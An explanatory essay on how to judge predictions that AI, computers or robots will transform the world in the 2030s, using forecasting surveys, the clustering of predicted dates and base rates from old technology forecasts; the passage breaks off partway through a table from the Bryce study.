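# Judging predictions of a 2030s turning point in AI, computers and robotics: surveys, clustering and base rates

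## Stating the prediction so that it can be checked

For more than thirty years, scientists, inventors and company heads have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI), computers or robots will change the world in the 2030s or nearby years. Many of these forecasts are based on the idea of a technological singularity, in which people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs better machines, and from then on change goes beyond what earlier experience could predict. Other forecasts are less sweeping, and concern such things as the price of computing power or a robot that can clean a house.

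One can judge such a forecast by studying the technology. There is also a good deal of evidence about forecasting itself, because many of the dates in earlier forecasts have passed and researchers have asked large numbers of specialists for their own dates. That evidence helps only once it is clear what would count as the forecast coming true.

### What people have predicted

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and gave a later date. His abstract predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". In the body of the paper he wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before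 2005 or after 2030." He named the years because, he admitted, AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year claims for the past thirty years. Even so, the paper has two deadlines, 2023 in the abstract and 2030 in the body.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made separate forecasts for computers and robots. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected the necessary hardware "in cheap machines in the 2020s". In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he gave 2040 as the date for "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being", but the line under the article's title gives 2050.

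The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges chatting by text cannot reliably tell it from a person, and that the Singularity will arrive around 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that between those dates self-improving AI and nanotechnology "will unite humans and our machine creations as never before", and that people will connect the upper layers of their brains to the cloud. The publisher's jacket copy makes the stronger claim that AI will become "superintelligent" during the 2030s, but anyone scoring Kurzweil's predictions should use his own text.

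In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post that Fortune (2026) dates to June 2025, OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote, "In the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different." In the next paragraph, he thought it likely that they would be "wildly different" from every earlier period.

The wording is much more precise on Metaculus, a website where volunteers attach probabilities to questions with written rules. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) covers one particular version of the test. In October 2025 its 525 forecasters gave it a combined probability of 85%. A related question, on whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, stood at 96%.

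### Why nobody can score a "turning point"

A turning point here means a change large enough to alter most work or daily life. Such a change is worth caring about, but the definition is too vague for scoring predictions. Altman's two sentences, for example, would both count as correct if people in 2039 still love their families and swim in lakes but AI has replaced office workers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* about the same post's forecasts for specific years. One forecast is that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Mowshowitz pointed out that much depends on the "may" and on what counts as a task in the real world. Factory robots that carry materials along buried wires were already doing such tasks in 1999.

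More careful arguments can also leave the forecaster to decide what separates a turning point from an ordinary decade, even when the arithmetic is laid out. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) how Kurzweil reached 2045 in his 2005 book. He estimated that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. Spending of $10¹² a year would then add at least 10²⁶ computations per second annually, roughly the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil held that this would not yet be a singularity, because it would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected the yearly addition to be a billion times larger. AI Impacts found it unclear why the larger quantity should transform society when the smaller one does not.

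Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, proposed extracting from each prediction the part that observation could refute. They thought Kurzweil's claim about the Turing test was already testable, but another author's "Omega point" in 2040 needed a careful reading to establish what would count as one and, more importantly, what would not. They warned that it is easy to interpret an opponent's claim so broadly that it must fail, or a friend's so narrowly that it cannot, and that the aim is the most reasonable testable version. That version usually rules out less than the original seemed to, which makes it less exciting but more likely to be true.

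### A bet that shows how

Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have had a bet on the Turing test since 2002. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. The Long Now Foundation, which administers long-term bets, oversees this one. Kurzweil published the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), and they show how much work it takes to make one claim checkable.

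A committee of three runs the test: one member for each side and a third whom those two choose. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, who try to seem as human as they can. Each judge chats by text with the computer and all three foils for two hours apiece, making 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer passes if it fools at least two of the three judges and if, when the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils. It has until the end of 2029 to pass. The rules define a human as a person without machine enhancement by the standards of 2001, which is sensible because one of the bettors expects people to merge with machines. A session must contain at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee will have to decide.

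The committee is useful in cases like that of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that passed a different version of the Turing test in 2014. Kurzweil, who stood to gain from accepting the result, posted a transcript and rejected it, and he expects a long period of dubious claims. Forecasters are not always so strict about their own record. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found Kurzweil's assessment of his earlier predictions very inaccurate. A test can also fall out of use before the prediction's deadline. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge University, the field largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, so fewer people may care about the bet's result even though it will still have a winner.

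### Three claims for the 2030s

Adding the same five parts (event, test, place, deadline and judge) turns "the 2030s will be a turning point" into claims definite enough to bet on. The thresholds below are only examples.

| | AI | Computers | Robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | AI takes over most of today's paid tasks | Computing power becomes as cheap as Kurzweil forecast | Household robots become ordinary |
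| Test | Of the 1,000 tasks that filled most working hours in 2027, employers report that AI does at least 500 more often than people do | A machine costing at most $1,000 in 2005 dollars sustains 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second | At least half of households have a mobile robot that vacuums, dusts and takes out the rubbish, and runs for six months without a specialist's help |
| Place | United States | On open sale in the United States | United States |
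| Deadline | 31 December 2039 | 31 December 2033 | 31 December 2039 |
| Judge | A survey body that both sides name in advance | An independent testing laboratory | The same survey body |

The AI test counts tasks because a survey of workers would miss people whose jobs had already disappeared. The threshold of "at least half" comes from the word "most" in the definition of a turning point. The robot's chores come from Moravec's own list of what robots would do by 2010, and the six-month period comes from his account of what industrial customers demanded.

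The computer claim looked precise, but it left several things open. A chip can do far more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so the test has to specify the length. It also has to specify which dollars the price is in, whether rented time counts (here it does not), and when the "early 2030s" end. The claim tests a premise on which several of the more ambitious forecasts depend. Its success would not be a turning point in itself, since cheap hardware doesn't change anyone's work until someone uses it.

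### Demonstration, product, wide use

Both the AI claim and the robot claim require wide use because a technology can work in a laboratory decades before it matters to most people. In October 1995 Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego and drove itself more than 95% of the way, controlled by a laptop. Moravec reported this in 1999 as a sign of what was coming. In 2024 Kurzweil was still listing driving among the startling recent achievements of AI. Someone who had predicted in 1990 that cars would drive themselves by 2000 could cite Navlab V as proof, but anyone waiting to buy such a car in 2000 would have judged the prediction wrong.

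Commercial sale is a separate stage, and sales may stay small for a long time. Engineers developed the buried-wire method for guiding factory vehicles in the 1960s. By Moravec's count, only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide in 1999, and most of the factory and warehouse vehicles among them still followed wires. Companies had meanwhile built more advanced machines that steered by walls and doorways. Industrial customers were eager at first, but most lost interest when they found that every route change required an expensive specialist. Reliability was the other obstacle. The best laboratory robots of the time could wander office corridors for days before getting lost, but buyers wanted six months without trouble and returned machines that got stuck in a corner after one perfect month.

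A forecast that doesn't specify a stage therefore has at least three possible dates. The forecaster can pick the earliest and a critic the latest, because the wording allows both.

### Three meanings of "in the 2030s"

Dates cause a confusion of their own. Suppose a forecaster holds these beliefs about one of the events above:

| Period | Chance that the event falls in it | Chance that it has happened by the end |
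| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2030 | 30% | 30% |
| 2030–2039 | 35% | 65% |
| 2040–2059 | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The forecaster's median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, falls in the 2030s, at about 2035 if the 35 percentage points are spread evenly over the decade. The event has a 65% chance of happening by the end of 2039, but only a 35% chance of happening between 2030 and 2039. A newspaper could report any of these figures as "expert expects breakthrough in the 2030s", but that headline is wrong if it means that the event will probably happen within the decade.

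If an event has a better than even chance of happening in the 2030s, its median date must fall in that decade, and a median in that decade means at least an even chance by the end of 2039. Neither implication holds in reverse. If 25 points in the table moved from the 2030s to the years before 2030, the chance by 2039 would still be 65%, but the median would fall before 2030 and the chance of the event happening in the 2030s would drop from 35% to 10%. An arrival in 2028, for example, would fulfil a prediction of "by 2039" but not one of "in the 2030s".

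The probabilities also change as time passes without the event. If it has not happened by January 2030, the 30 points assigned to earlier years drop out, and the chance for the 2030s rises to 35 out of the remaining 70, or 50%, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else.

Real forecasts show why a prediction's exact rules and dates matter. Alongside Barnett's question, Metaculus listed another on when an AI will first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. Its central date in October 2025 was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. If that date is a median, it suggests a chance not far above one half by the end of 2029, compared with 85% for the Kurzweil–Kapor version, which has a similar name but different rules. The 96% for parity before 2040 covers all years through 2039, so it doesn't show how much of the probability falls before 2030.

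For a group, "median" may also mean the middle answer, which can mislead. If three people's own medians are 2028, 2035 and 2070, the group's median is 2035, although only one of the three has a median in the 2030s.

### Comparing a new forecast with old ones

Even a checkable claim about 2039 cannot be checked until then, unless it comes true early, but we can check now how similar forecasts have done. The share of them that came true is the base rate. If 12 of 40 comparable forecasts came true, the base rate is 30%. Those 40 forecasts are the reference class, and choosing it is the hard part. Armstrong and colleagues noted evidence that reasoning from a group of similar cases improves accuracy in at least some fields, and also that people who reason this way rarely justify their choice of group. Kurzweil's Turing-test forecast could be grouped with forecasts of hardware prices, where steady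 trends have helped, or with Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine, which did not arrive in the twentieth century. The base rate may be very different in the two groups.

It helps to compare forecasts with similar horizons, the horizon being the number of years between making a forecast and the date it names. Vinge's was 37 years, taking his outer limit, and Moravec's for the human-level robot was 41, so a record of success at two-year forecasts may be a poor guide to either. Scorers also have to choose a tolerance window, the span of years around the named date within which they will count a forecast as correct. A forecast for the 2030s is much the same as a forecast for 2035 with a window of five years on either side. A wider window makes every forecaster look better, so scorers have to use the same window for the old forecasts and the new one.

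Once the claim is fixed, it is best to start by measuring how much forecasts actually cluster around the 2030s, since the clustering may have causes unrelated to the technology. The second step is to find the base rates, so that the past record is known before reading the expert surveys. After the surveys, the next step is to check how the forecasters did on questions already settled, which shows how much to trust their current answers. The last step is to combine all of this into a probability.

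## Measuring how predictions cluster around a decade

Predicted dates for human-level AI do cluster, but they seem to cluster around a certain number of years after the prediction more than in a certain decade. This matters for predictions about the 2030s because "about twenty years from now" meant the 2030s in 2014 but means the 2040s in 2026.

Most of the evidence comes from a single collection of 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 that predicted when AI with abilities comparable to a person's would arrive.

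### One date for each prediction

The 95 predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If it gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if it summarised several experts, he used the median expert's date. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about something short of human-level AI or well beyond it, since the list held roughly equal numbers of both.

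Phrases such as "within thirty years" called for a judgement, because they can mean a range or a deadline. For example, the thirty years in the abstract of Vinge's 1993 paper give a date of 2023 (a horizon of 30 years) if they are a deadline, but a midpoint of 2008 (15 years) if they are a range that starts at once. The body of the paper gives a range of 2005 to 2030, which has a midpoint of 2017 (24 years).

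Armstrong and Sotala then counted the years from each prediction to its date. Of the 62 predictions they classified as expert, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they classified as non-expert. Together, that is 34 of 95 predictions, or 36%. If the dates had been spread evenly over the following fifty years, a ten-year range would have held only 20% of them. The predictions therefore cluster somewhat in this range, but the other 61 are scattered widely. Gaps of fifty years between experts' predictions were common, and seven predictions set dates beyond 2100. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for this range.

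Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s. The horizons formed much the same pattern, and they thought it fairly likely that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, which ruled out recent predictions with long horizons. There were also no successful predictions to compare with the failures, since nobody had built a human-level AI. The resemblance does suggest that several decades ago people already favoured a date about twenty years away.

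### The mislabelled column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public data had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, but none for who was an expert. The column had eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The entry was "expert authority" for 62 predictions and something else for the other 33.

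That label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons for their date and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. AI researchers who offered a model or an argument went into the other group. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, because the collection included several predictions from each of them. This overlap makes the agreement between experts and non-experts less surprising, although these repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data.

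The error removes the evidence that experts choose dates no better than anyone else. It does not affect the bump, because the 34 predictions fall in the 16-to-25-year range however they are labeled.

Armstrong supplied a new breakdown using AI Impacts' groups. It separates researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, from other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. This time he used a wider range, 10 to 25 years. The table lists his percentages beside the median dates that AI Impacts calculated for predictions made since 2000.

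| Group | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead | Predictions since 2000 | Their median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 6 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 41 | 2042 |

Armstrong saw a clear tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The 54% for AGI researchers is 7 people out of 13, and it would have been 38% if two of the seven had named a more distant date. The 13% for others looks like one prediction out of eight. Armstrong's overall share is 36%, the same as in the original count, even though the range is 50% wider, so the predictions are less concentrated in these data.

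### What the median of 2037 means

AI Impacts had edited the collection before Armstrong regrouped it. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version with 65 predictions instead of 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also removed some entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, and added a few that the original search had missed.

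It replaced Armstrong's single date with two. The "minimum probable year" (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY) is the latest year by which a statement implies that it is less likely than not to exist. Someone who says that AI will arrive in about 2045 gets 2045 for both. Someone who disagrees that we will have it in 2050 gets a maxIY of 2050 but no minPY.

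The median minPY is 2037 and the median maxIY is 2033. The mean is 2067 for both, because a few people named very distant dates. Armstrong's method gives a median of 2030 on the same 65 predictions, so the choice of rule can shift the median by as much as seven years. A minPY can also be later than the date the person had in mind. If someone who expects AI by 2020 is asked whether it will arrive by 2060 and says yes, their minPY is recorded as 2060.

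The median of 2037 combines predictions from two periods. Those made before 2000 have a median minPY of 2024, and those made since have a median of 2042. Since both fall outside the 2030s, the combined median does not show agreement on that decade.

The later predictions also differ by group. AGI researchers and futurists had medians in the early 2030s. (The futurists' is 2030 on the dataset page and 2031 in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.) The median for other AI researchers was 18 years later than for AGI researchers, so a journalist who wrote in 2015 that experts expected human-level AI in the 2030s would have been right only about the AGI researchers. About 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did, according to Grace (2015) in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, and the mix of the two groups can move an "expert"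 median by about two decades.

Grace offered three reasons for the gap. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, as people generally do. They may know something the rest of the field doesn't yet know. Or people who think AGI is near may be the ones who choose to work on it, which would make their predictions earlier on average even if everyone in AI were sensible and equally well informed. She compared the shapes of the groups' curves and concluded that all three reasons fitted about equally well.

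### Dates near the end of one's own life

One possible explanation for the bunching, among several, is that people expect a great technology to arrive in the last years in which they could still benefit from it.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed this among colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she plotted the dates that people had publicly predicted for this copying against the years in which they would turn 70. Brooks, a colleague, later wrote that the years matched for every one of them. Maes did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine took up the idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, which also credits the journalist Joel Garreau. Kelly proposed as a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He collected predictions of the singularity and found that about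 half did so, assuming everyone lived to 100. That assumption is generous, since it gives a 40-year-old forecaster another 60 years. Kelly also remarked that the average predicted date for the singularity at the time, 2040, was about when most of the baby-boom generation would be dead.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter claim that people set the date close to their own expected death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. The 16-to-25-year range describes the data better, because it held 36% of the predictions despite being slightly narrower.

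AI Impacts used a test that doesn't depend on the width of a range. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive when they turned eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a seventy-year-old in ten, so horizons would shrink steadily with age. In the cleaned data, the correlation between age and horizon is −0.017, which is practically zero. Comparing people of different ages also separates this explanation from a habit of saying "twenty years", since both give the same date for a sixty-year-old but different dates for everyone else.

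The law may still hold for some claims about the 2030s. As AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out, copying a mind into a computer might save someone from dying, while human-level AI would not do so directly. Kurzweil's prediction that people will connect their brains to the cloud is closer to what Maes studied than a forecast about office work is.

### Bold voices

Public predictions are not a fair sample of what people believe, because they come from people who chose to make them. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2150 has little reason to write an article about it, and a newspaper has little reason to print one. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several such selection effects. One is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't hold.

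Surveys reduce the problem by asking people who would not otherwise have spoken. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. In three cases, the survey's median fell inside the range of the statements. In the other four, the survey's predicted date was 23, 11 and 7 years later than the statements and 2 years earlier, for an average of just under ten years later. AI Impacts put the difference at "on the order of a decade" on its dataset page and at less than a decade on its page about publication bias. The surveys and statements were only roughly matched, and one set of interviews counted as both. The true gap may be larger, because a minPY taken from a statement can be later than the date the speaker believed.

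Surveys of specialists still have some selection effects. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter AI research, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this may make experts' predicted dates decades earlier.

The same problem affects newer collections. In *2025 in ai predictions*, part of a yearly series on the forum LessWrong, jessicata warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect AI to be impressive soon. A reader of an earlier list, *2023 in AI predictions*, complained that nearly all of the forecasts had short timelines. The compiler replied that long timelines seemed like the default and so perhaps stood out less, and then added two sceptics. One was the economist Robin Hanson, who gave "Centuries" as his answer for when AI would eclipse people at almost all tasks.

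This kind of selection explains why few public predictions give distant dates, but not why there is a bump at 16 to 25 years, because selection alone should favour a date five years away even more.

### The twenty-year habit

That leaves the simplest explanation, which is that people tend to say powerful AI is about twenty years away. That is soon enough to make the speaker's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can prove the speaker wrong during the current stage of their career. Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, is a thirty-year version, which holds that any forecast will place powerful AI thirty years after the forecast is made.

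If people were aiming at a fixed date, their horizons would shrink by a year every year, whereas if they always expected AI the same number of years away, the predicted date would move back a year every year. In AI Impacts' data, horizons did not shrink. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon is 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 have similar spreads. The share expecting AI within any given number of years differs by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily be chance.

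This is weak evidence for a fixed horizon. Most of these predictions came within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a drift to show. The six earliest, from before 1980, were also unusually optimistic. All six had horizons below the overall median of 30 years, and the probability of that happening by chance is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts how Matthew Barnett tested Platt's Law by fitting a line to the same data. The line did not match the law well when he included every prediction. When he dropped all dates after 2100, a step he called "super arbitrary", the match became tolerable, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. The newsletter's own view was that the average predicted date has receded by roughly a year per year if one compares 1960 with today, but that this isn't obvious for the period after 1980.

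The range of years that counts as "about twenty or thirty" should be set before examining the forecasts. If 16, 25 and 32 years all count, few forecasts will fall outside it. The rest of this test uses Armstrong and Sotala's range.

### Testing habit against the calendar

If a person always predicts that AI will arrive in 16 to 25 years, the range of years they name depends on when they make the prediction. The last column shows how many of the ten years in that range fall in the 2030s.

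| Year of the prediction | Years that the habit produces | Number in the 2030s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 2021–2030 | 1 |
| 2010 | 2026–2035 | 6 |
| 2014 | 2030–2039 | 10 |
| 2020 | 2036–2045 | 4 |
| 2023 | 2039–2048 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2042–2051 | 0 |

Under this habit, predictions made from 2005 to 2014 would name years from 2021 to 2039, and the share naming the 2030s would be highest among those made at the end of the period. The habit alone could therefore explain much of the decade's popularity in forecasts from those years. It does not explain new forecasts of the 2030s made since 2024. Someone who names the 2030s in 2026 is looking 4 to 13 years ahead, while someone with the old habit would name the 2040s, 2050 or 2051.

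Many current forecasts are nearer than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, puts the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power in the 2030s. It also notes that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In jessicata's 2025 list, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, says AGI "just feels like a decade" away, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years.

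| Forecast | Made in | Date | Years ahead | Within 16–25 years? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large survey of AI researchers: machines outperform people at every task | 2023 | 2047 | 24 | Yes |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2024 | About 2045 | 21 | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy report: powerful AI | 2020 | 2052 | 32 | No |
| Sutskever: AI learns as well as a person | 2025 | 2030–2045 | 5–20 | In part |
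| Karpathy: AGI | 2025 | About 2035 | 10 | No |
| Markets and computing-power models: AGI | 2026 | 2030s | 4–13 | No |
| Some company leaders: AGI | 2026 | 2027–2030 | 1–4 | No |

Even the two that fit probably did not come from the habit. Kurzweil gave the date 2045 in his 2005 book, when it was 40 years away. It entered the 16-to-25-year range in 2020 and will leave it after 2029 only because time passes. A similar survey a year before the one counted here had a median of 2060, 38 years ahead. If respondents always chose a date the same number of years ahead, the median would have moved to 2061, but it moved to 2047.

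Checking a person's earlier forecasts is the best way to tell the cases apart. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that his forecast "now means" a 50% chance of AGI in the next three years, so he had kept the same date as it drew nearer. Moravec instead moved his date later. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, but by 1999 his date for a robot with human intellect was 2040.

Across the field, predicted dates have recently moved closer to the present. Sarma and colleagues found this in surveys, markets and computing-power models, although they stressed that the size of the shift depends heavily on how each defines its target. In the 2023 list, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said, "Everyone has gone from 30-50 years, to 3-5 years." New evidence or a change in whose predictions get heard could produce this shift, but it would not occur if forecasters kept predicting the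 same date or the same number of years ahead.

### Shorter round numbers

The 2025 list sorts 74 predictions made that year by when they fall due. Of these, 54 fall due by the end of 2030, 16 from 2031 to 2039, and 4 later. jessicata noticed a significant cluster of people predicting very large effects by 2030.

These figures aren't directly comparable to the 36% in the older data. The list is a convenience sample from someone who prefers near-term predictions because they can be checked sooner. It also includes forecasts about data centres and films, and some by people who expect little to happen. Even so, the years cluster in a familiar way, with 16 entries under 2030 and 11 under 2035, but only one for 2032, 2033 and 2034 together. Many of the original predictions say "within five years" or "in the next decade", which in 2025 meant 2030 and 2035. Forecasters still seem to prefer round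 horizons, but shorter ones.

The method of counting can also create a prediction for the 2030s, as a few of these forecasts show. The list dates Sutskever's forecast of five to twenty years to 2045, the far end of his range, while Armstrong's midpoint rule would date it to 2037. The same rule would move the physicist Steven Byrnes's "probably 5 to 25 years" for the next breakthrough in AI methods from 2050 to 2040. Neither man named the midpoint year. A count of forecasts for the decade should keep the ranges, or at least report how many of the dates are midpoints.

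### Why a fit doesn't make a forecast wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, was suspicious of a 2020 report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, because it put powerful AI 32 years ahead, close to the thirty years in Platt's Law. In a dialogue he imagined, the report's defenders reply that a valid method might point to 2050 whatever year it was used in, and that theirs would also have given roughly 2050 if applied to earlier years. Running a method on the information available ten years earlier is a sensible check, because if it gives the same date, the horizon isn't built into the method. Yudkowsky was unconvinced, and expected people to be publishing estimates of thirty years until two years before powerful AI arrived.

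A constant horizon can also be a reasonable belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing that changes this. The chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.97 to the power *n*, which falls to one half after about 23 years. The forecaster's median is therefore 23 years away whether the forecast is made in 1990, 2010 or 2026. An observer who sees only the predictions can't distinguish this forecaster from one who repeats the same horizon out of habit. The reasoning is sound, but giving the result as a date without saying how wide the uncertainty is would be misleading.

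The habit of predicting human-level AI in about twenty years can still produce a correct forecast. If human-level AI arrives in 2046, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2026 will have been right, including those who said it without thinking. To show that a forecast is mistaken, one has to find a specific error in it. Moravec's 1988 forecast had a horizon of 22 years, well inside the range. His projection of computing power was nearly exact, with computers reaching in 2008 the level he had set for 2010, but he was wrong to assume that human-level AI would come with it.

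## Finding a base rate in published lists of technology forecasts

Lists of old forecasts are the easiest place to look for a base rate, because once the dates have passed, anyone can count how many came true. Researchers have done this for forecasts about computers, weapons, farming, population and much else, and found success rates from 10% to over 80%. Much of the difference comes from how they graded the forecasts, so a rate means little unless you know the grading rule.

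### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The most famous list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the century, so the final deadline was 33 years away.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts grade every item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant something that might still happen. Grades 4 and 5 were for predictions that were wrong or made the panellist wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. An item passed if its average grade was 2 or lower, and fewer than half did. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a review for Open Philanthropy, puts the share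 at about 45%.

Averaging the grades can give odd results. If four panellists give an item a 1 and four give it a 3, it averages 2 and passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. If six give it a 2 and two give it a 3, it averages 2.25 and fails, although six of the eight think it has. Muehlhauser accepted that averaging grades of this kind is technically wrong, but guessed that it made little difference to the overall result.

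Three of the four best-rated items were about computers and communication: cheap high-capacity communication links, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The fourth was a range of uses for lasers. Two of the four worst-rated items were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months or years. The other two were nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

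Albright sorted the whole list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributed the difference to the fact that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what it would make possible.

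Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better than 45%. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion giving it a "great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. On a modest reading that Muehlhauser considered, "great likelihood" meant something like 65% to 90%. He thought it more likely that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities at odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on (17% to 83%), which implies that the items on the main list were above 83%. They were overconfident on either reading. Readers of confident forecasts for the 2030s can bear in mind that developments two of the best-regarded futurists of their time called "very likely" came true a little less than half the time.

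### What changes when someone else grades

Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, was surprised by Albright's result because his own and his colleagues' forecasts had scored much higher. He regraded the 100 items, trying to be strict, and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

The two gradings of the list differ by only about four percentage points. Any study that reports a single percentage must also decide how to count near misses, and that decision changes the result much more. Hines's figure is 49% if near misses count as failures, about 62% if they get half credit, and 74% if they get full credit.

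Clear wording also helps graders agree. Albright's panellists differed greatly in how many items they thought had happened, but they agreed closely on plain statements such as the one about satellite broadcasts. They agreed least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

A third team graded the same book by a different rule, taken from the largest of these studies, and passed 12 of the 32 forecasts it could check, or 38%. Its sample included forecasts about population and the labour force, so this was not a regrading of the 100 innovations.

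### The Bryce study and the 30% rule

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts when choosing what to fund, so it commissioned a study from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports the results. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, published between 1964 and 2000, partly for their analytical rigour. They include *The Year 2000*, two NASA studies, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and several United Nations reports. Bryce dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts.

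The analysts extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from the remaining 16, and judged 761 of them clear enough to assess. They then looked for at least two independent sources on whether and when each event had happened. They settled 435 forecasts, though 67 of those rested on a single source that seemed to be the authority on its subject.

A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had a ten-year horizon, so it succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecast named a range of years, the analysts used that range instead.

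By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. (The figures by subject add up to only 147, or 34%.) Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, with 47 successes out of 128, or 37%. Population forecasts succeeded 41% of the time, and economic forecasts did worst, at under 20%.

The success rate hardly changed with the horizon, and Mullins found no statistically significant difference between long and very long forecasts. The rule makes this comparison misleading for anyone judging predictions about the 2030s, because it gives longer forecasts a wider window, which is easier to hit by luck. Mullins calculated the chance of a lucky hit by assuming that each event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, enough to cover the longest forecast plus the largest error in the trimmed data.

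| Horizon | Successes | Success rate | Chance of hitting the window by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
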